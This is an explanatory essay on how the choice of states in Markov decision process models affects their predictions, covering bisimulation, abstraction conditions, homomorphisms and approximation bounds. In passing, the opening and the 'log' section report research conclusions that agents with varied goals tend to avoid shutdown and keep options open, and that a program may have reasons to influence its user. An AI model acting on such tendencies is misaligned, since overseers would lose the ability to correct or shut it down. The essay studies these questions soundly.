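# How the choice of states changes what formal models of agents predict

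## What are the states in a model of an agent, and who chooses them?

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that makes choices in an environment, such as a robot, a game-playing program, an animal or a person. Reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards), decision theory and the study of advanced artificial agents all rely on such models. Most of these models begin with a list of states, the different situations the agent can be in, and somebody has to draw up that list. The same delivery robot in the same building could be modelled with one state for each room, one for each square centimetre of floor, or one for each combination of position and battery charge.

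Researchers then draw conclusions from the model, such as that one action is best or that agents with very different goals would all avoid being switched off. Some of these conclusions stay the same when the modeller divides the environment more coarsely or more finely, but others change, and a few reverse. Distinguishing them requires some terms, most of them from reinforcement learning.

### Markov decision processes

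The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it as a series of discrete steps. At each step, the agent receives a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. To specify an MDP, the modeller lists the states and actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward for each step.

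A very small MDP has five states. At Start, the agent has two actions, L and R. L leads to Off, and R leads to Room. At Room, L leads to Desk and R leads to Window. Off, Desk and Window are permanent, so the agent stays there whether it chooses L or R. This MDP could represent a robot that either shuts down for good or enters a room and settles in one of two places.

A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. For example, "R at Start, then L at Room" is a policy that leads to the desk. How good a policy is depends on the rewards and on the discount rate $\gamma$, which here satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so delayed rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards from that state onwards.

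Suppose each step spent at Desk pays 1, each step at Off pays 0.5, and the other states pay nothing, with $\gamma = 0.9$. An endless stay at Desk is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Room is one step earlier, so it is worth 9 to an agent that is heading for the desk, and Start is worth 8.1. Off is worth 5 on arrival, or 4.5 seen from Start. An optimal policy is one that attains the highest possible value, and here it takes R and then L. For an agent with $\gamma$ below 0.5 the verdict flips, since the extra step of waiting now costs more than the desk's better pay brings in. Writing $R(s)$ for the reward of a state, the general rule for optimal values is

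$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s').$$

With this kind of discounting, there is always a policy that is best from every state, as Jiang (2019) recalls in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. So one can identify the best action at Room without knowing how the agent got there.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward may depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto call this "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", because the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Their example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office shows how easily a model fails to meet this condition. The model has two states, battery high and battery low, and a search that begins on high leaves the battery high with a fixed probability $\alpha$. But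 a real battery that has just powered five searches in a row is surely more likely to drop to low on the next one than a battery fresh from the charger, and the two-state model cannot represent this difference.

A finer state that records the charge in per cent would fix this. Abel (2020), in the dissertation *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a modeller can typically restore the Markov property by including the last few steps in the state. Jiang extends this idea, noting that a system the agent only partly observes becomes an MDP if the state is the whole history of observations and actions. A choice of states can therefore fail the Markov property by leaving out too much information, but never by including too much.

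### Merging states, and the weights that merging needs

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each state of a detailed model (the ground model) to a state of a simpler one (the abstract model). Several ground states may map to the same abstract state. Abel's example is a wide hallway with an exit along its far end. The ground states are the cells of a grid $N$ cells wide and $M$ cells long. Only the position along the hall matters for getting out, so an abstraction can drop the position across it, which reduces the $N \times M$ ground states to $M$ abstract states.

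An abstraction $\phi_2$ is coarser than $\phi_1$ if it merges every pair of ground states that $\phi_1$ merges, a definition that *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) adapts from earlier work. The finest abstraction keeps every ground state separate, and the coarsest merges them all into one. Many pairs of abstractions have no order. In the five-state example, an abstraction that merges Desk with Window is neither coarser nor finer than one that merges Off with Desk. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that, for one ranking built on the coarser-finer relation, the overwhelming majority of abstractions could turn out not to be comparable. The instruction "use a finer model" is therefore incomplete, because there are many ways to refine a model.

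Merging states is not enough to define a model. Vereecken and colleagues give an example with five ground states. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Taking action a next leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. Once 2a and 2b are merged, action a leads from the merged state to state 3 with probability 1 if the agent arrived by action a, and with probability 0 if it arrived by action b. The transition probability now depends on the agent's previous action as well as its current state, so the Markov property no longer holds.

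To get an MDP back, the modeller assigns each ground state a weight $w(s)$, with the weights inside each abstract state adding up to 1, and averages:

$$p_\phi(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, a) = \sum_{s \in \bar{s}} w(s) \sum_{s' \in \bar{s}'} p(s' \mid s, a), \qquad r_\phi(\bar{s}, a) = \sum_{s \in \bar{s}} w(s)\, r(s, a).$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{s}'$ are abstract states, and the sums run over the ground states inside them. With equal weights on 2a and 2b, action a in the merged state leads to 3 half the time and gives an average reward of 0.5. With all the weight on 2a, it always leads to 3 and gives no reward. Both weightings produce valid abstract models of the same environment under the same abstraction, but the models differ in how often action a leads to 3 and in its average reward.

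One natural source of the weights is the agent's own behaviour. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) weights each ground state by its share of the visits to the merged state under a given policy. If the agent always takes action a at state 1, the merged state in the resulting model leads only to state 3. If the agent starts to vary its choice, the model changes even though the environment has not. *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs* (2024) describes two constructions that avoid a single set of weights. One lets the weights differ from action to action. The other replaces each probability and reward with an interval, then solves for the most and least favourable models within those intervals. For the merged state above, the interval for the probability of reaching state 3 would run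 from 0 to 1, which is correct but too wide to be much use.

The weights have no effect when merged states have the same rewards and, for every action, the same probabilities of reaching each merged group, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. A coarser model can meet this condition when a finer one doesn't, as the hallway shows. If the modeller merges the cells of only one row, a step forward from that row could end in any column of the next, with probabilities that depend on the weights. If the modeller merges the cells within each row, a step forward leads to the next row with certainty, whatever the weights are.

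### Three things called "the state"

Writers on agents use the word "state" for at least three things, and arguments about the right states often slide between them.

One option is to treat each state as the full condition of the world. Nobody works with such states directly. Vereecken and colleagues point out that the raw states of the true environment are out of reach, so every MDP already rests on some representation of them, usually an unstated one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world, emphasizes the further difficulty that such an agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world.

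The states in a model can also be what the agent receives. An artificial agent has an interface, a pair of encodings that determine what it receives as its state and what it can output as an action. A robot's received state may be a camera image, and two conditions of the world that produce the same image are the same state to the robot. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) formalizes this idea, using biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term "Umwelt" for the world as an animal experiences it. The events the agent can distinguish are only some of those available to an outside observer.

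A state in the model is what the modeller writes down, such as "battery high" or "Room". It need not match what the agent receives. For example, a can-collecting robot may have a voltmeter accurate to two decimal places, while the modeller's model of it has two states. Sutton and Barto say that such choices of representation are at present "more art than science".

Even the line between agent and environment is partly the modeller's choice, and the received state changes with it. In an exercise about driving a car, Sutton and Barto ask whether there is a right level at which to define the driver's actions or whether the choice is free. The actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques where the tyres meet the road, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Jiang shows that the choice affects the mathematics. Programs that learn to play Atari video games commonly shrink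 the screen image before passing it to a neural network. A modeller can count the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the optimal value function it is supposedly learning is in general different.

Jiang's smallest example has one action and two equally likely situations, A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0. The learner cannot tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If A and B are modeled as two states, their true values are 1 and 0, and both predictions are wrong. If they are modeled as one state with a random reward, the true value is 0.5 and the prediction is right. The learner's average reward is 0.5 under either description, because it has only one action. But with perfect data, a standard performance guarantee gives a lower bound on reward of 0.5 under the one-state description and −0.5 under the two-state description.

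Turner (2021) argues in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* that the choice of states is less free than it looks. A trained policy has definite input and output formats. Once the designers have settled these, the environment determines the rest of the MDP, provided that what the agent sees next depends only on its present observation and action. Someone who models the "game over" screen in Pac-Man as an astronomical number of separate states is therefore making a false claim about the agent's input format. In the discussion below the post, Adam Shimi objected that this moves the choice to the interface: a designer could give the Pac-Man agent only three states, one for the ghost, one for the start and one for living happily ever after. Turner agreed that no one architecture is the right one, and proposed making a separate prediction for each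 possible encoding.

Turner seems to be right, at least about the received state, when a system already exists and its input format is documented. The argument is less useful for a system that nobody has built yet, because its encoding has yet to be decided, or for a person, whose input format nobody can look up.

### The same environment with a log

The five-state example can be redrawn so that the state also includes a log of the agent's first two actions. Turner quotes this idea from a commenter called ofer, who imagined a student writing up every action in a blog that no one reads. The log doesn't affect the robot or the room, but it makes some situations distinct that were the same before.

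| State with log | State without log | L leads to | R leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, log empty | Start | Off, log L | Room, log R |
| Off, log L | Off | Off, log LL | Off, log LR |
| Room, log R | Room | Desk, log RL | Window, log RR |
| Off, log LL | Off | itself | itself |
| Off, log LR | Off | itself | itself |
| Desk, log RL | Desk | itself | itself |
| Window, log RR | Window | itself | itself |

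Drawn as a diagram, the plain version is asymmetrical. One branch runs from Start to Off and ends there, while the other runs to Room and then splits towards Desk and Window. The logged version is a symmetrical tree in which two branches leave Start, each splits in two, and the robot stays in whichever of the four final states it reaches. In this version, a robot that has shut down still "chooses" L or R at the second step, but the choice affects only the log.

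The function that drops the log is a state abstraction from the seven-state model to the five-state one. As long as rewards ignore the log, the weights make no difference, because all three versions of Off have the same reward and lead only to Off. But the logged model also allows rewards that the plain model can't express, such as 1 for Off with log LR and 0 for Off with log LL. Turner makes the general point in the same discussion that the representation of states and actions determines which reward functions can be written down. When the versions of Off have different rewards, the reward for the merged Off state depends on the weights.

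Models like these two are used to make four kinds of prediction, and adding the log might change any of them. The most basic is which action is best, for instance whether R is still the right choice at Start for an agent with given rewards. Another is how large an agent's side effects are. Designers who want to penalise an agent for disturbing its surroundings need a measure of disturbance, and they have to decide whether it should count a changed log entry.

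Other predictions are about tendencies across goals. Turner and Tadepalli, summarizing an earlier theorem, write that in fully observable environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive and keeps its options open. "Most" presupposes a way of counting reward functions, which are functions of states. People also attribute incentives and agency to systems, saying for example that a program has a reason to influence its user, or that a thermostat is or is not an agent. These attributions also start from a model whose variables somebody chose.

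## When can states be merged without changing the best action?

Merging the cells across the hallway did no harm, but merging 2a with 2b did. The condition that distinguishes these cases predates reinforcement learning. In 1960 the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell studied it for Markov chains, which are random processes that move between states with fixed probabilities and involve no choices. Suppose an observer sees only which block of merged states the process is in. If, within every block, all the states have the same probability of moving into any given other block, the observer still sees a Markov chain, whatever the starting point. Kemeny and Snell named this property lumpability.

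Kim Larsen and Arne Skou, who wanted to know when two probabilistic processes behave alike, defined a similar relation in 1989 for processes with several actions, and called it probabilistic bisimulation. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, brought the idea to MDPs, where rewards matter too. In the form that Givan, Dean and Greig published in 2003, an equivalence relation on states is a bisimulation if any two equivalent states $s_1$ and $s_2$ satisfy, for every action $a$ and every equivalence class $C$,

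$$r(s_1, a) = r(s_2, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s' \in C} p(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in C} p(s' \mid s_2, a).$$

Two equivalent states must lead to each group of equivalent states with the same probability, though the particular states they lead to can differ. This definition is circular, since whether two states are equivalent depends on which of their successors are equivalent, but the circularity is harmless. Keeping every state separate always satisfies the definition, so every MDP has at least one bisimulation. The useful task is to find the coarsest one.

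### Splitting blocks until nothing changes

Dean and Givan's algorithm starts with too few blocks and splits them. The logged robot model has only seven states, so the algorithm can be run by hand. The rewards are the same as before, and Off gives a reward of 0.5 whatever the log contains.

1. Group the states by reward. This gives three blocks: Start, Room and Window (reward 0), the three versions of Off (0.5), and Desk (1).
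2. Test the zero-reward block against the Desk block. Action L takes the robot from Room to Desk with probability 1, and from Start or Window with probability 0. Room therefore gets its own block.
3. Test what is left, Start and Window, against the Off block. Action L leads there from Start but not from Window, so these two separate as well.
4. Test the Off block. From each of its three states, both actions lead back into the block with probability 1, so it stays whole. The other blocks have one state each and can't split.

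The five remaining blocks are the five states of the plain model, so the algorithm has removed the log even though its instructions don't mention one.

The algorithm splits blocks of states only when it has to. At every stage, each current block is a union of blocks of the final partition. Two states in the same final block have the same probability of reaching each final block, so they also have the same probability of reaching any union of final blocks. States with different probabilities of reaching a current block must therefore be in different final blocks. Dean and Givan use this to prove that every starting partition has exactly one coarsest refinement with the required property, though uniqueness for a given reward isn't enough reason to call that partition the correct one. They also show that the best policy for the reduced model is a best policy for the original.

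The number of splits is at most the number of final blocks, and the number of tests grows with the square of the number of final blocks. In practice, a list of all states may be too long to write down, so Dean and Givan describe states by variables. Their example has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, and a reward of 1 whenever A is true. Grouping by reward gives two blocks. The algorithm then divides the A-false block according to B, because B affects the chance that A becomes true. This leaves three blocks in place of eight states, and none of the blocks depends on C. Finding the coarsest partition is NP-hard if each block must have a logical formula in a standard form, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Faster procedures that split too much are still safe, because they only leave a larger model than necessary.

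### The robot and its log

The log can be removed from any MDP whose rewards don't depend on it, however long the log is. Adding a log of the agent's actions to an MDP makes each state a pair $(s, \ell)$ of an original state and a log. We call two pairs equivalent if they have the same $s$. Equivalent pairs have equal rewards because the rewards don't depend on the log. Action $a$ changes $\ell$ in a fixed way and moves $s$ to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, so the probability of reaching the class of $s'$ is the same for every $\ell$. Both conditions hold, so the logged and unlogged models are bisimilar.

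Bisimilar models also have the same best actions. Write $Q^*(s, a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. For the robot at Start, this is 8.1 for R and 4.5 for L. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives an argument for histories that also applies to the log. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the $Q^*$ of a logged state and the $Q^*$ of its unlogged counterpart. The values of the best actions then also differ by at most $\delta$. Both models give the same immediate reward and the same probabilities of reaching each class, so any gap must come from the values one step later, which are multiplied by the discount rate $\gamma$. Hence $\delta \le \gamma\delta$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $\delta$ must be 0. Every action therefore has the same value in both models, so the best actions are the same.

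Without the proviso about the reward, merging states can change the best action. Suppose that Off with log LR gives a reward of 1 per step, Desk gives 0.5 and every other state gives 0, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the logged model, the best plan is to shut down and then choose R, which is worth 8.1 from Start, against 4.05 for the desk. If the modeller merges the three versions of Off with equal weights, Off gives a reward of 1/3 per step and is worth only 3 from Start. This is less than the desk's 4.05, so the best first action changes from L to R.

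Whether two states are bisimilar thus depends on the reward. In the plain model, Desk and Window stay separate if only Desk gives a reward, but merge if both give the same reward. If the reward is the same everywhere, the coarsest bisimulation puts all the states into a single block, however complex the environment. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, give the example of a robot washing dishes, for which two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper can count as one state. A robot told to redecorate would need to tell them apart.

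### Five conditions for merging

Bisimulation preserves the whole one-step model, which is more than an agent needs to act well. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) arranged five conditions for merging states from the strictest to the most permissive. They restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. They consider using the merged states for planning and for Q-learning. Planning means solving the abstract model, with its averaged rewards and probabilities. Q-learning needs no model. The learner keeps an estimate for each action in each abstract state, and after every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate at the next abstract state.

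| Condition | What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Reward and class probabilities for each action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | Value of each action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
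| $a^*$-irrelevance | A best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may not settle, but the action they rank highest is optimal |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | A best action | Can fail | Can converge to a worse policy |

Each condition implies the one below it, if "every policy" in the second row means every policy that acts alike in merged states. A policy that acted differently in two bisimilar states could earn different amounts from them. The convergence results also need the usual assumptions that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, which *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) restates for $Q^*$-irrelevance.

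A small grid world from Walsh and colleagues shows how the abstractions in the lower rows reduce the number of states. Each state consists of a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter, where the colour and counter each have $d$ settings. The agent can move, advance the counter for a penalty of 1, or advance the colour for a penalty that rises with the current colour. The counter doesn't affect any reward, so $Q^*$-irrelevance discards it. $Q^*$-irrelevance must keep the colour, because the colour changes the value of the colour action. But that action is never the best one, so $a^*$-irrelevance discards the colour too. Discarding the counter reduces the number of states from the order of $d^2$ to the order of $d$, and discarding the colour as well makes the number independent of $d$.

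Dropping the colour is safe because the merged states share a best action, and that action has the same value in each of them. The other actions' values may differ between states, so an inferior action's estimate is an average that can move up and down as the weights change. This is why Q-learning may fail to settle while the agent's behaviour keeps changing. But none of the values being averaged is higher than the best action's value, so the average can't be either.

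The last condition would let the modeller discard Y as well, since the best action can be read off from X alone. Here planning goes wrong. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, have a smaller example of the same failure, with four states and no discounting. Two of the states have X = 0, and in either of them the agent chooses between two actions:

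- "solid" pays 0 and leads to a rich state with X = 1, where both actions pay 3 and end the episode;
- "dashed" pays 1 and leads to a poor state with X = 1, where dashed pays 1, solid pays 0, and the episode ends.

Solid is the best first action because it leads to a total of 3, while dashed leads to 2. In the rich state both actions are equally good, and in the poor state dashed is better, so the rule "solid if X = 0, dashed if X = 1" is optimal and doesn't use Y. But if the rich and poor states are merged, both first actions lead to the same state, and dashed gives a higher immediate reward. The agent therefore takes dashed and ends up with 2. No choice of weights prevents this, because the merged state has the same value after either action.

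Jong and Stone credit Andrew McCallum with the underlying point that the distinctions an agent needs to carry out the best policy may not be enough to find it. The learner has to pass the value of the rich state back to X = 0, which it can't do if the model has no rich state. They propose ignoring the variable only inside a temporary subroutine, which a learner can abandon wherever it does worse than the basic actions. They test this on a simulated taxi with 500 states, where the passenger's destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is on board.

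### Relabelling the actions

All five conditions compare an action in one state with the action of the same name in another. For example, in a ten-by-ten grid with a goal in the north-east corner and a fixed penalty per step, the cells just west and just south of the goal are mirror images, but they aren't bisimilar, because moving east reaches the goal from the first and hits the wall from the second.

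An MDP homomorphism, which Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto developed from the theory of finite automata, allows for this. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, presents it as a general framework for shrinking MDPs. It consists of a function $f$ on states together with, for each state $s$, a function $g_s$ that gives each action its name in the abstract model. The abstract model has to satisfy

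$$\bar r(f(s), g_s(a)) = r(s, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar p(\bar s' \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' : f(s') = \bar s'} p(s' \mid s, a).$$

If $g_s$ leaves every action name unchanged, this is bisimulation again. In the grid, folding the square along the diagonal through the goal, and swapping east with north and west with south on one side of the fold, reduces the 100 cells to 55. To act, the agent finds its folded cell, looks up the best abstract action, and translates the action name back if it is on the swapped side.

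Rosas (2026) argues in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* that such cases are often the norm. In walking, "advance the free leg" means a command to the right leg when the left foot is planted, and to the left leg when the right foot is planted. A method that only merges states has to treat these two situations as unrelated. The size of the smallest faithful model therefore depends on how the designer named the actions as well as on the states, and a poor choice of names can hide a symmetry.

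### Merging by value when the result is not Markov

Most of these conditions assume that the ground model is already an MDP. Hutter instead lets the environment depend on the whole history in any way, and uses an abstraction $\phi$ to map each history to one of finitely many states. The merged process may then be far from Markov. Hutter shows that if all histories in the same abstract state have the same $Q^*$ for each action, the modeller can still average over them with any weights, solve the resulting MDP as if it were a true description, and obtain the correct optimal values and an optimal policy.

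In the exact case the proof is short. Write $U(s)$ for the optimal value that the histories in abstract state $s$ have in common. For each such history $h$,

$$Q^*(h, a) = \sum_{s', r'} P_\phi(s', r' \mid h, a)\,[\,r' + \gamma\, U(s')\,],$$

where $P_\phi$ is the probability that the next abstract state is $s'$ and the next reward is $r'$. These probabilities may vary from one history in $s$ to another, but the left side doesn't. Averaging both sides therefore leaves the left side alone and replaces $P_\phi$ on the right with the transition probabilities of the averaged model. The true values thus satisfy the optimality equation of the averaged model. That equation has only one solution, so solving the averaged model must return the true values.

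Hutter's four-state example shows the cancellation. The states are 00, 10, 01 and 11, the action has no effect, and the abstraction keeps only the last digit of each state. The rewards depend on $\gamma$, and $\gamma = 0.5$ gives convenient numbers.

| State | Merged into | Reward | Chance that the next state ends in 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
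| 01 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

States 00 and 10 are far from bisimilar. One pays something and stays among the states ending in 0 half the time, while the other pays nothing and always leaves. But the states ending in 1 are worth more, and the extra reward at 00 exactly makes up for reaching them less often. Now give 00 a weight of $w$ and 10 a weight of $1 - w$. Merged state 0 pays $w/6$ and returns to itself with probability $w/2$, so its value must be

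$$\frac{w}{6} + \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \left(1 - \frac{w}{2}\right)\cdot\frac{4}{3}\right] = \frac{w}{6} + \frac{2}{3} - \frac{w}{6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The weight drops out, and the same happens for merged state 1. A modeller who guessed the weights would still get every value right.

The same modeller could get many other predictions wrong. In the merged model, the process stays in state 0 half the time if all the weight is on 00, but never stays if all the weight is on 10. The model's predictions about how long the process remains in state 0, or what would happen under a different reward, therefore depend on the weights. A bisimulation predicts timing correctly, whereas merging by $Q^*$ guarantees only correct optimal values and best actions.

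Equal values also keep a non-Markov merger from misleading a learner. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-state environment in which a careless merger makes the next state depend on events arbitrarily far back. An agent that enters the merged state and repeats one action $N$ times can tell which original state it is in only by remembering what happened $N + 1$ steps earlier, so adding the last few steps to the state does not solve the problem. Because the averaged model changes with the agent's behaviour, some algorithms with a guaranteed limit on their mistakes in the original environment can make arbitrarily many in the merged one. Allen and colleagues therefore train representations to be Markov, but they find full bisimulation too restrictive for this purpose because it applies even to policies that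 treat merged states differently.

Hutter extends the exact result to histories that share only a best action and its value, the analogue of $a^*$-irrelevance. The value must be shared here as well, as a two-state counterexample shows. Let $\gamma = 0$, so that only the immediate reward counts. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, while $\beta$ gives 0 and 1/2, so $\alpha$ is better in both states. But $\alpha$ always leads to state 0, whereas $\beta$ leads to each state half the time. If the modeller merges the states and weights them by how often each action's own policy visits them, $\alpha$ averages 1/6 and $\beta$ averages 1/4, so $\beta$ is the better action in the merged model. This reversal requires different weights for the two actions, because $\alpha$ would stay ahead under any single set of weights. Hutter's example works for every $\gamma$ below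 2/5, and others exist for every higher $\gamma$.

The requirement of a shared best action is easier to remove, at least in theory. One can rename the actions after each history so that the best one always has the same name, and then only the values need to match. But someone has to learn the renaming without already knowing the best policy. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends Hutter's framework to merging states and actions jointly, and removes the condition that merged histories share a policy.

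Taken to its limit, merging by value gives a striking bound. Round the $Q^*$ of every action to a grid, and put two histories in the same state if their rounded values agree. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a set $A$ of actions, Hutter shows that a model with at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

states yields a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. The size of the environment doesn't appear in the formula. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 57,600 states are enough for any environment whatsoever, though at $\gamma = 0.9$ the figure is already 900 million.

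This construction requires $Q^*$, and anyone who has $Q^*$ can already read off the best action without a smaller model. Hutter raises this objection and replies that the theorem is useful for choosing among candidate abstractions, because if at least one of them represents $Q^*$ well, a learner can look for it without checking whether the merged process is Markov. That seems right, but the learner can't judge an abstraction just by solving its abstract model, since even an abstraction that merges every history into one state gives an MDP with a consistent solution. To detect a bad merger, the learner has to compare the model with a finer one and see whether the values or the best actions change.

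## How much is lost when the merged states are not quite alike?

Bisimulation requires probabilities to match exactly, but the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments or estimates. Suppose a model has four states and a single action. Win gives a reward of 1 per step, Lose gives 0, and both are permanent. States s and t give no reward and lead to Win or Lose. From s, each has probability 0.50, while from t, Win has probability 0.51 and Lose 0.49. With $\gamma = 0.9$, s has a value of 4.5 and t has a value of 4.59, so treating them as one state would hardly matter. They still aren't bisimilar, because their probabilities of reaching Win differ, and even a difference of one in a million would be enough. A new estimate of a single probability can therefore change the smallest bisimilar model from three states to four.

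*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) uses an example like this to argue that bisimulation is too strict. It replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance that stays small when the states differ only slightly.

### A distance between states

In the version given in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the distance between two states is

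$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big).$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second, $W_d$, is the transport distance between the two distributions over next states. Each distribution can be pictured as heaps of earth on the states. Moving an amount $m$ from state $x$ to state $y$ takes $m \times d(x,y)$ units of work, and $W_d$ is the least total work needed to turn one set of heaps into the other. For s and t, this means moving 0.01 from Lose to Win.

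Like the definition of bisimulation, this one is circular, because $d$ appears on both sides. We can solve it by starting with every distance at 0, computing the right-hand side, and putting the results back in.

| Round | Distance from Win to Lose | Distance from s to t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.0171 |
| Limit | 10 | 0.09 |

Each round multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate distances by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one solution. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) uses the same argument.

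Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, and their optimal values never differ by more than the distance. For s and t, the distance and the difference in optimal value are both 0.09. In other models the distance can be much larger than the difference in value, because it takes the maximum over all actions, including those that no competent agent would choose. Two states with the same value and the same best action can therefore still be far apart.

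Ferns and colleagues also tried a simpler distance, which treats all pairs of non-bisimilar next states as equally far apart. Suppose one state always leads to s, another always leads to t, and neither gives any reward. These two states differ in value by 0.081, which is also the transport-based distance between them. The simpler distance, in the same units, is 9 out of a possible 10, because it ignores how nearly bisimilar s and t are. In a test on a five-by-five grid, the simpler distance was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But at $\gamma = 0.9$, as Ferns and colleagues raised the tolerance for merging, the result went abruptly from no merging to all states merged into one.

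Both distances compare actions by name, so they treat the mirror-image cells beside the goal in the ten-by-ten grid as different. In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2008), Taylor, Precup and Panangaden instead match each action in one state with the most similar action in the other. This puts mirror images at distance 0 and gives a tighter limit on the difference in optimal value.

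### What a small mismatch can cost

A modeller can use such a distance by choosing some seed states and merging each with the states within $\varepsilon$ of it. Ferns and colleagues show that the values in the merged model are then wrong by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. These errors reduce the agent's reward only if they lead it to choose worse actions. Merging s with t loses no reward, since there is only one action to take, but in other models a slight error in value could make an agent choose badly repeatedly.

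*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017, revised from a 2016 conference paper) puts a limit on the loss itself. The agent finds the best policy for the merged model and then follows it in the original environment. If the modeller merges two states only when their $Q^*$ values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, the limit follows in three steps.

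1. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in any action's value in the merged model. Averaging over merged states adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and errors in the next state's value add at most $\gamma\delta$. So $\delta \le \varepsilon + \gamma\delta$, which gives $\delta \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The merged model may overrate one action and underrate another, so a single choice can cost the agent up to twice this amount, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
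3. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step. The discounted total is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The square makes the result very sensitive to the discount rate. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a bound at or above that figure is uninformative. The bound reaches that figure once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$.

| $\gamma$ | Highest possible value | Bound on the loss for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | The bound is empty from $\varepsilon =$ |
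|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, merging states whose values agree to within 0.01 loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same tolerance gives no guarantee. To get one, the modeller would have to match values that can be as high as 100 to within 0.005, or one part in 20,000.

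The same bound explains the form of Hutter's formula for how many states are enough for any environment. Rounding $Q^*$ in steps of $\eta(1-\gamma)^2/2$ keeps the loss below a target $\eta$. The range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$ contains $2/(\eta(1-\gamma)^3)$ such steps for each action, and Hutter's formula has a 3 in place of the 2.

A modeller who doesn't know $Q^*$ might prefer to compare rewards and transition probabilities, as bisimulation does. If these agree to within $\varepsilon$, the bound of Abel and colleagues is

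$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1 + \gamma(|S| - 1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of ground states. It enters because the condition allows an error of $\varepsilon$ in the probability of reaching each abstract state, and these errors can add up. With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 1,800 on a scale that ends at 10. So although exact bisimulation is the stricter condition, near-bisimulation with this tolerance gives a much weaker guarantee than near-equal values.

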